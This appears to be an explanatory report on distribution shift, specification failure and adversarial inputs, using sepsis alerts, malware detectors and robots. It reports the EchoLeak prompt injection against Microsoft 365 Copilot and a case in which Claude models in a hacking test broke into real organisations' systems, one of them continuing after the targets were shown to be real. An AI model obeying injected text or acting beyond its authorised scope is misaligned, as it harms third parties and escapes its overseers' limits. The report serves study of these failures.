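# Distribution shift, specification failure and adversarial inputs in deployed AI systems: how to prevent, find and assure against them in hospitals, computer security and robotics

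## Three kinds of failure and the three settings

A machine-learning system learns from examples, and its developers test it on further examples. It can do well in those tests and still fail in use. Distribution shift occurs when conditions in use differ from those in the examples. Specification failure occurs when the system does exactly what its training rewarded, but that was not what anybody wanted. An adversarial input is one that somebody has crafted to make the system err. People who deploy or assess such systems need to tell these failures apart because the remedies differ. For example, collecting more patient records will not help a hospital much if the records use the wrong definition of sepsis, and a one-off repair will not help much against an attacker who will study it to find a way around it.

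### A sepsis alert, a malware detector and a robot among people

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals screen for it with software from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Epic's first model, released in 2018, used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The second version, from 2022, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A missed case can delay treatment.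 False alerts take up staff time, and enough of them lead staff to ignore later alerts.

A malware detector examines a file, or a record of what a program does as it runs, and classifies it as malicious or harmless. Security software often immediately blocks or quarantines files classified as malicious. A missed detection can let ransomware into a company's network, while a false alarm can disable a legitimate program on every machine that runs the detector.

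Robots that share space with people include robotaxis and robot arms, and either can strike somebody. A robotaxi uses data from cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate. A robot arm moves in response to camera images and, if it runs a vision-language-action model, a written instruction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) saw relatively little potential for harm in systems that only make recommendations, and more in systems that control machinery directly, because people cannot necessarily correct what those systems do. A nurse can examine the patient before acting on an alert, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi has no comparable chance to check its decision before it acts.

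### Measuring errors

Three measures of accuracy recur in all these fields, and a real set of counts makes them easier to follow. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospitalisations in a Boston-area network where the second Epic model ran silently, with no alerts reaching staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them. At an alert threshold of 25 the results were as follows (the right-hand column follows from the specificity that the study reports):

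| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | about 3,830 |
| No alert | 399 | about 27,070 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires, which was 62% (650 of 1,049). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire, which was 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 14.5% (650 of about 4,480), so staff would have seen about six false alerts for every true one.

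The last figure is low because sepsis is rare. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall to about 5% at a prevalence of 1% and rise to about 27% at a prevalence of 7%. Low prevalence is a bigger problem in malware detection. If one scanned file in 10,000 is malicious, only about 9% of the alarms from a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be correct.

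Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. The table counts each hospitalisation once. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC) fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

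### Distribution shift

Let x stand for an input and y for the correct answer. P_train(x, y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs in the data that developers used to build and test the system, and P_deploy(x, y) describes the same for the data it meets in use. Distribution shift means that P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y). Either distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

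The usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A robot arm moves from a bright laboratory to a dim warehouse. The images look different, but an image of a hand still shows a hand.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes more common among a hospital's patients, while those who have it show the same signs as before.
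- In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes. Attackers take up a remote-administration program that only IT departments had used until then, so a file that the detector rightly passed last year now deserves an alarm.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define the first two in the same way but restrict concept drift to cases where the input distribution stays fixed. The broader definition, which allows the input distribution to change too, suits deployed systems better because the inputs and their relationship to the correct outputs often change together.

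Label shift changes P(y | x), as concept drift does. When sepsis becomes more common, for example, a given set of readings is more likely to mean sepsis. But under label shift, this change follows from Bayes' rule. If the odds of sepsis double across the hospital, they also double among patients with any given set of readings, so the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. The term "concept drift" is best kept for changes that this kind of correction cannot fix.

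Telling covariate shift from concept drift is harder because it requires correct answers from the place of use, which often arrive late or never. Amodei and colleagues called the covariate-shift assumption very strong and untestable, and warned that relying on it could lead to silent failures. They also describe speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did very poorly on noisy ones but gave wrong answers with high confidence.

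Real shifts usually combine more than one kind of change. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. If only that frequency had differed, a single model set to 60% sensitivity would have had the same specificity everywhere, but specificity ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. MetroHealth in Cleveland, with the lowest incidence, had a higher positive predictive value (0.20) than the University of Michigan (0.13), where sepsis was more than twice as common. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, so the model was not identical across sites, but the patients clearly differed in more than how often they had sepsis.

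### Specification failure

A specification is everything that defines success for a system: the stated requirement, the label or reward it learns from, and the measure its testers apply. Specification failure occurs when the system meets its specification but does not do what people wanted. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) separates three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer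 wants, and a robot can score well on it in ways the designer did not foresee.

The first Epic sepsis model shows the same gap in a hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a critic of the model explains that Epic had in essence developed it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Clinicians miss some cases of sepsis, and an alert that always agreed with them would miss the same patients. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. On close to 40,000 hospitalisations, the area under the curve was 63%, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported. A malware detector can have the same kind of fault if its developers take their labels from existing antivirus products, because it learns to miss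 what those products miss.

Systems that learn by trial and error from a reward can satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming. In one of Rudner and Toner's examples, a boat in a racing video game earned the most points by circling in a harbour instead of finishing the race, even though it repeatedly caught fire.

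### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system err. A malware author can keep rewriting a program, without changing what it does, until the detector passes it. Somebody could alter a road sign so that a robotaxi misreads it. Few people would gain from fooling a sepsis alert, which is one reason the hospital literature concentrates on distribution shift and labels.

Systems that use language models to read text have their own weakness, prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to company data. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed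 the vulnerability.

An error rate averaged over ordinary inputs is a poor measure of how well a system resists adversarial inputs, because an attacker needs only one input that works and can search for it. A claim of resistance is therefore meaningful only with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Where the grouping comes from

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. In the first group, the designer chose the wrong objective, so harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In the second, the objective is right, but checking it often takes too many resources. In the third, which includes distribution shift, the objective is right, but the system errs because it has too little data, its data are poorly chosen, or its model is too simple. Their scheme leaves out deliberate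 attacks because they treated security as a separate subject.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the distinction into a test. It introduced small grid-based games, each with a reward that the learning program sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. A game poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem, a category that includes distribution shift and adversaries, if they are identical. The two learning programs tested became quite good at earning the visible reward, but they struggled to reach the best scores in the robustness games and did badly on the hidden score in the specification games.

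In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind added a third area, assurance. Their post, announced in *new deepmind ai safety research blog*, offered specification, robustness and assurance as a working classification for technical safety research. A workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference adopted it. In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses the older grouping, listing shift and adversaries together as robustness problems.

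Distribution shift and adversarial inputs both show up as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, so it makes sense for a researcher to pair them. For somebody running a system, the pairing hides a practical difference, because only adversarial inputs come from an opponent.

### Three questions that tell the failures apart

The first two questions below are based on the distinction Amodei and colleagues made between a wrong objective and poor data. The third is about attackers, whom they left out.

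| | Distribution shift | Specification failure | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enough data from the place of use cure it? | Yes, if the data include correct answers | No, if the labels stay the same | For a time |
| Would it remain if the system matched its labels perfectly? | No | Yes | No, if the match covered the attacker's inputs too |
| Does the cause respond to the defence? | No | Seldom | Yes |

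The word "seldom" allows for systems that learn from a reward. When designers close one loophole, further training may lead the system to another, even though no one intends harm.

The questions are most useful when the data alone are misleading. Suppose a malware detector's sensitivity falls month by month, and its logs show what looks like ordinary drift in malicious files. Programmers of every kind may have moved to new tools, or malware authors may be rewriting whatever the detector catches. Retraining on fresh labelled samples restores the detector in either case, so the first question does not separate the two explanations. The second does not either, but the third does. If new tools are the cause, errors stay low after retraining until the tools change again. If malware authors are responding to the detector, misses return soon after each update and cluster in the malware families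 the detector had just learned to catch. In that case, the past rate of decline is a poor guide to the future, because it depends partly on what the defender does.

Sepsis alerts also change the data later used to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert may prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics, so that the patient meets the definition and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They also note that sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates after the new model was introduced, which is evidence against a large effect. Clinicians affect the data by responding to the alerts, without trying to defeat them, and the remedy is a label that depends less on what clinicians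 do. The same label also leaves out patients whose sepsis was never treated. More records from the same hospital, labelled the same way, would still leave them out, so this part of the problem is a specification failure.

Some poor performance fits none of the three kinds of failure. All four health systems had tuned the Epic model on local records, yet the area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with the lowest figures at the two systems made up only of specialist referral hospitals. Wong and colleagues point to sicker patients and to sepsis that begins in hospital, which earlier research had found harder to predict. More local data might help somewhat, but the readings in the record may not contain enough information to distinguish the patients with sepsis from the others in time.

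In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. This would be distribution shift if the training data held too few such people, or specification failure if the designers had told the system to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues that neither explanation gets to the cause. Uber employed an operator to catch the mistakes that everyone expected a test vehicle to make, but the operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on operators, although they could. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to an inadequate safety culture.

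## Stating what the system must do

To judge whether and how a system has failed, people need a statement of what it should do. Developers produce this statement in four steps, deciding first on the purpose, then the written requirement, then the label or reward, and finally the test measure. Rudner and Toner call the purpose the ideal specification and the other three together the design specification. The entries below are typical of hospitals, computer security and robotics.

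| Step | Sepsis alert | Malware detector | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer deaths through earlier treatment | No malicious program runs | Goods move and nobody gets hurt |
| Written requirement | Alert staff before they would have acted anyway | Block malicious files and leave legitimate ones alone | Slow down when a person is near |
| Label or reward | Culture, antibiotics and worsening organ function | Votes of antivirus products | Points for each delivery, minus a penalty for contact |
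| Test measure | Area under the curve on past patients | Share of malware caught at a fixed false-alarm rate | Speed violations per thousand runs |

Each step can lose something from the one before, and later steps rarely reveal the loss, so each step needs its own check. For example, if the label is wrong, the test data usually carry the same wrong label, so the system still scores well.

### Purpose

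In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Its most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset reached an area under the curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project rejected the neural networks. Another program, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

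The models had learned the risk of death under the care that patients usually received, P(death | x, usual care), where x is the patient's record. The project needed the risk if the patient was sent home, P(death | x, sent home). These risks differed greatly for patients with asthma, and a hospital that followed the model could have sent home people whose good results depended on intensive care. Testing the models on other patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) calls the result a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The asthma pattern is correct for insurers because they want to know what will happen under usual care.

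The check at this step is to ask which decision the output will change, and whether that decision also affected the outcomes in the data. If it did, somebody who knows how the hospital works should look at what the model has learned. Nobody could do this with the neural networks, so although the project team knew several ways to correct them for asthma, it could not tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

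Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a model that people can read term by term:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, E[y] is its expected value, β₀ is a constant, and g converts a probability to the scale on which the terms add up. Each fⱼ is a curve for one item in the record, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of items. The model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert could see the term and set it to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

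This check works only for patterns that look odd to a reader, so it will probably miss a misleading pattern that fits medical expectations. Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of its effect, because related items such as wheezing can carry some of the same information.

### The written requirement

A written requirement rests on assumptions about the system's surroundings and can become dangerous if one of them is false. Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by asking them to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three such tests, Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions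 set no limit on where the models could search, presumably because a limit seemed unnecessary in a sealed environment. Anthropic thought the models would probably never have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but revised that view in September 2026 after finding a fourth case. One model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions would probably have helped. Another model continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the wording of the task explains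 only part of what happened in that case.

A team can check a requirement by listing the factual assumptions behind it and asking what the system would do if each were false. For example, an instruction that relies on the internet connection being closed is safe only if somebody has tested the connection. An instruction to attack only certain named machines doesn't need that test, because it is safe even if the connection is open.

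The Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a harder case, because the requirement depended on something the vehicle had to perceive. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again to leave the traffic lane and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

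Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) sets out the rule behind this second movement. After a collision, the software either pulled the vehicle over or kept it stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact and selected the pull-over response. Cruise's published summary of the engineering investigation adds that a map data error contributed by preventing the software from registering that the vehicle was already in the outermost lane.

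Either correct perception or a more cautious rule would have been enough to prevent the dragging. The existing rule would have kept the vehicle still if the software had perceived the pedestrian correctly, and it had evidence to use because a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Even with the same faulty perception, a rule could have kept the vehicle stationary after it hit any unidentified object in the road, until a remote operator had looked. That rule needed no further information, since the vehicle had braked because its software treats such objects as possible pedestrians. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already pulling over by then.

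Either change would have prevented the dragging, but the rule was the better place to fix the problem. The vehicle's own body blocks its laser sensors close to and beneath it, so its designers could have known that perception would be poor just after a collision. Moving needlessly can also kill somebody, which is far worse than needlessly blocking a lane. Pulling over does have a benefit, since a stationary car can hold up ambulances, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that such criticism may have led to the pull-over rule, although the investigators gave no reason beyond the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. Even so, waiting a few seconds for an operator would have added little to the disruption.

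Developers can check rules like this one by asking what happens if the system misjudges each condition in either direction. In doubtful cases, the system should then take the less harmful action. Developers should go through the conditions systematically, because their sense of what is plausible is a poor guide. A pedestrian hit in one lane can easily land in the next, yet Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the events of that night "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

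The list of requirements can also have gaps. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Before the other car hit the woman, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. A slower vehicle would have had more time to stop. Developers can take requirements from traffic law, but they can also miss some or implement them badly, as Waymo's later recall over stopped school buses also showed. A complete requirement also states the system's operating limits, which are the conditions under which people may use it.

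### The label or reward

A learning program needs a recorded quantity to predict, and the quantity that matters is often missing from the records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

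The study used the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs and health records. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). But the score predicted cost almost equally accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The discrepancy arose because less is spent on Black patients, on average $1,801 a year less than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Although the program did not use race as an input, an accurate forecast of cost still understated Black patients' needs.

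Two sets of figures from this study are easy to confuse. The researchers first simulated a selection without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known when a forecast is made, so it measures the size of the problem, not the effect of a better label. To measure that effect, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different labels. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year.

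Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores and the 26.9% expected from choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

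Developers can check the choice of label as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by comparing the score with a second measure of the goal for each group and by training models on other plausible labels to see whether they select different people. All the models in the study predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so overall accuracy would not have revealed how much the choice of label mattered.

The same label can also mean different things in different places. CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) gives the example of dementia codes in hospital records, which may follow brain imaging and a specialist's examination at an academic centre but only a hurried visit at a rural emergency department. Non-specific codes appeared in more than 75% of American dementia hospitalisations between 2016 and 2018. The paper proposes adjusting predictions for the quality of each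 patient's coding, but tests this only on synthetic records. Specialists can measure the problem directly by reviewing a sample of records at each hospital, though this is slower.

Developers of malware detectors face a similar difficulty, because nobody can examine millions of files by hand. Many therefore take their labels from services such as VirusTotal, which scan a file with dozens of antivirus engines. They count a file as malicious if at least a chosen number of engines flag it. With a low threshold, some harmless files are labelled malicious, while with a high one, new malware that few engines recognise yet is labelled harmless. The label can also depend on the scan date, since two engines may flag a file today and thirty may flag it in a month.

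Counting votes works best if the engines make independent mistakes. Suppose ten engines each detect 80% of malicious files and the threshold is five votes. If their errors are independent, about 99% of malicious files receive enough votes. If all ten engines rely on the same detection data, they miss the same files and only 80% do. Real engines fall in between, since some vendors license or copy the detections of others. If the same votes also label the test files, a detector that correctly flags a file the engines missed is scored as raising a false alarm. Developers can check the labels by scanning the files again some weeks later and by asking analysts to examine a random sample, including files with no votes.

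A reward can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. A system that earns points only for finishing tasks has no incentive to stop when it cannot finish one properly. Anthropic trained two versions of the model that had persisted in its attack, one with exercises in which the task was impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward, and one without them. It released the second because staff found it more usable, but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In later simulated tests, Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning, such as explaining away a prohibition, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. The comparison used only 12 scenarios and another model did the grading, but it suggests that testing a system on impossible tasks is a useful check.

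### The test measure

Even with a sound label, a model with a good test score may not be a good one. Developers usually test on examples set aside at random from the data they collected. Many different models can do equally well on these examples but may behave very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent scores on such held-out data.

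A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that a robot arm must detect hands in camera images, and that every worker in the training images wears orange gloves. Let h be 1 if the image contains a hand shape and g be 1 if it contains orange, and let the model report a hand when

a·h + b·g > 0.5

If nothing else in the images is orange, h and g are always equal. Any a and b that add up to 1 then give the same answers and a perfect test score. In a warehouse where people work with bare hands, h is 1 and g is 0. A model with a = 0.9 still detects the hand, but one with a = 0.1 misses it. Which model the developers get may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

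In the pneumonia data, asthma did predict survival, so any model with the best possible score had to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Another of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The glove example is different because a reliable model would have been just as accurate on the test, but nothing in training favoured it.

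Developers can tell a structural problem from underspecification by training several models that differ only in their random starting values and running them all on stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. If all the models get worse by a similar amount, the problem is probably structural. If their ordinary scores agree but their stress-test scores diverge, the process is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found underspecification in all four.

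They describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares performance between groups, such as a sepsis alert's sensitivity in each ward. A shifted test changes the conditions, such as by darkening the robot's images. A contrastive test alters one feature of a single input, such as the colour of a glove, and checks whether the output changes when it should not. When a test exposes a difference, developers can add the missing condition to the written requirement, in this case that the robot must detect hands whatever the person is wearing. The method requires training a model several times, which is expensive for a large model, and a stress test can only examine a feature that somebody has thought of.

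### One rule in signal temporal logic

People usually have to interpret a written requirement before they can test it. For some requirements, engineers can avoid this by using signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The same formula then serves as both requirement and test measure. Take the rule that if a person is within 1.5 m of a robot, the robot's speed must be at most 0.25 m/s:

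G[0,T] ( d(t) ≤ 1.5 → v(t) ≤ 0.25 )

Here d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest person at time t, and v(t) is the robot's speed in metres per second. The arrow means "if … then", and G[0,T] means "at every moment from 0 to T".

The logic also gives a margin, a number that is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. An "if … then" statement is true when the first part is false or the second part is true. At each moment, then, the margin is the larger of d − 1.5, the amount by which the person is outside the zone, and 0.25 − v, the amount by which the robot is under the speed limit. The rule must hold at every moment, so the margin for a whole run is the smallest of these values:

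margin = min over t of max( d(t) − 1.5, 0.25 − v(t) )

A person approaches the robot in two runs, each with one reading per second. The runs differ only in the robot's speed at the last reading.

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1.5 | 0.25 − v | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
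| 3, first run | 1.2 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3, second run | 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first run passes with a margin of 0.05, set by the reading at two seconds. The second fails with a margin of −0.05 because the robot sped up again while the person was still close. The margin is more informative to a tester than a pass or fail alone. For example, if the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the first run is too close to the limit to count as a reliable pass.

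The margin can mislead because it compares metres with metres per second. A robot moving at 0.80 m/s when a person is 1.4 m away exceeds three times the speed limit, yet its margin is only −0.10 because the person is just inside the zone. Engineers can divide each quantity by a typical value before comparing them, or report the two parts separately. One reading per second would be too few in practice, because the robot could speed up and slow down again between readings.

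Writing the rule formally also exposes a decision that the English sentence hides. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf 1.2 m away, a robot moving at 0.80 m/s breaks the rule at once, since it cannot slow down in no time at all. The developers can make it move slowly near every blind corner, or they can allow it time to brake:

G[0,T] ( d(t) ≤ 1.5 → F[0,0.5] v(t) ≤ 0.25 )

F[0,0.5] means "at some moment within the next half second". Whether half a second is acceptable depends on how much harm the robot can do in that time, and cannot be derived from the logic.

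### What counts as a person

The main objection to rules of this kind is that nobody can write a formula that determines from pixel values exactly which camera images show a person. The robot therefore has to estimate d(t) with a learned perception model. If that model misses somebody, the estimate is too large and the robot passes its own check while moving at full speed beside them. A proof that the controller always obeys such a rule does not cover this case.

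One response is to replace "person" in the requirement with something that sensors can measure more directly. A laser scanner can stop a robot arm when anything comes within 1.5 m, whether it is a person or a trolley. This causes many needless stops, which can make a robot useless in a busy warehouse. Cruise's software similarly braked for unidentified objects, and Koopman places the crash within a wider debate about how to weigh false braking against slow reactions.

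Testers also do not need a definition in pixels, because they can fit people with position markers and measure the true distance without using the robot's cameras. The formula then applies to what actually happened, including any moment when the robot failed to detect somebody. This method works only in tests, and only for the people and situations that the testers include.

Engineers can also split the requirement in two. The controller must obey the formula for the estimated distance, and engineers can sometimes prove that it does. The perception model must detect nearby people at a stated rate, which engineers have to measure on images labelled by humans. If people come within 1.5 m of a robot 1,000 times a day and the perception model misses one approach in 10,000, somebody will be unprotected about once every ten days, even with a perfect controller. Whoever approves the robot can decide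 whether that is acceptable, given the robot's weight and speed.

Because of this objection, no one can claim to have proved the whole system safe, but the rule is still useful for the controller and for testing. The split depends on measuring the miss rate in the situations that matter most. An average over ordinary street scenes would have given little warning about the Cruise vehicle, whose sensors had a poor view of where the pedestrian was.

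## Testing performance under changed conditions

The usual test on randomly held-out examples measures how well a system does on more data of the same kind. A hospital about to switch on a sepsis alert needs to know how well the alert will do on its own patients over the coming year. Testers therefore have to choose test data that differs from the training data in the same way that the data in real use will. If the hospital is buying a model built elsewhere, the test patients should come from a hospital that supplied no training data. If a malware detector will scan next month's files, every test file should be newer than every training file.

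| How testers separate the data | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| By hospital | Reliance on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping | Changes over time, and hospitals unlike those in the test |
| By date | Decay as conditions change | Sudden changes that have not happened yet |
| By device | Reliance on one scanner or camera | Whether the device or the people it serves caused the difference |
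| By subgroup | Poor results that an average hides | Groups that nobody recorded or that are too small to measure |
| By controlled change to the scene | Which change causes a failure | Changes that nobody thought of making |

Hospitals, years, devices and groups of patients differ in many ways at once, so a model's lower score on one of them is evidence of a problem but doesn't identify the cause. For example, staff often bring portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so comparing machines also means comparing sicker patients with healthier ones. Darkening an image and running the model on it again does isolate the cause, because only the brightness changes.

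### Sepsis alerts in other hospitals

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of American hospitals had installed Epic's first sepsis model before anyone had adequately evaluated it. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

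The study also counted the patients whom the alert could have helped. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. This figure reflects the alert's purpose better than sensitivity does, because an alert adds little if the patient is already on antibiotics.

Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63 at Michigan, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic reported. The move to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap, because the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

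Later work held the definition fixed. Wong and colleagues ran the first model alongside its successor in four health systems, and the first model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The choice of hospital can therefore matter as much as the gap in the Michigan study. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

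A review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found that the sepsis model averaged 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies had tested first-generation models. The reply is fair, since the newer sepsis model outperformed the older one at all four health systems Wong and colleagues studied. With both models set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the newer model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the older model's.

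However, the new model needed different alert thresholds in different places. To catch 60% of cases, it needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At that threshold, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, so a hospital has to choose its threshold using data from its own patients.

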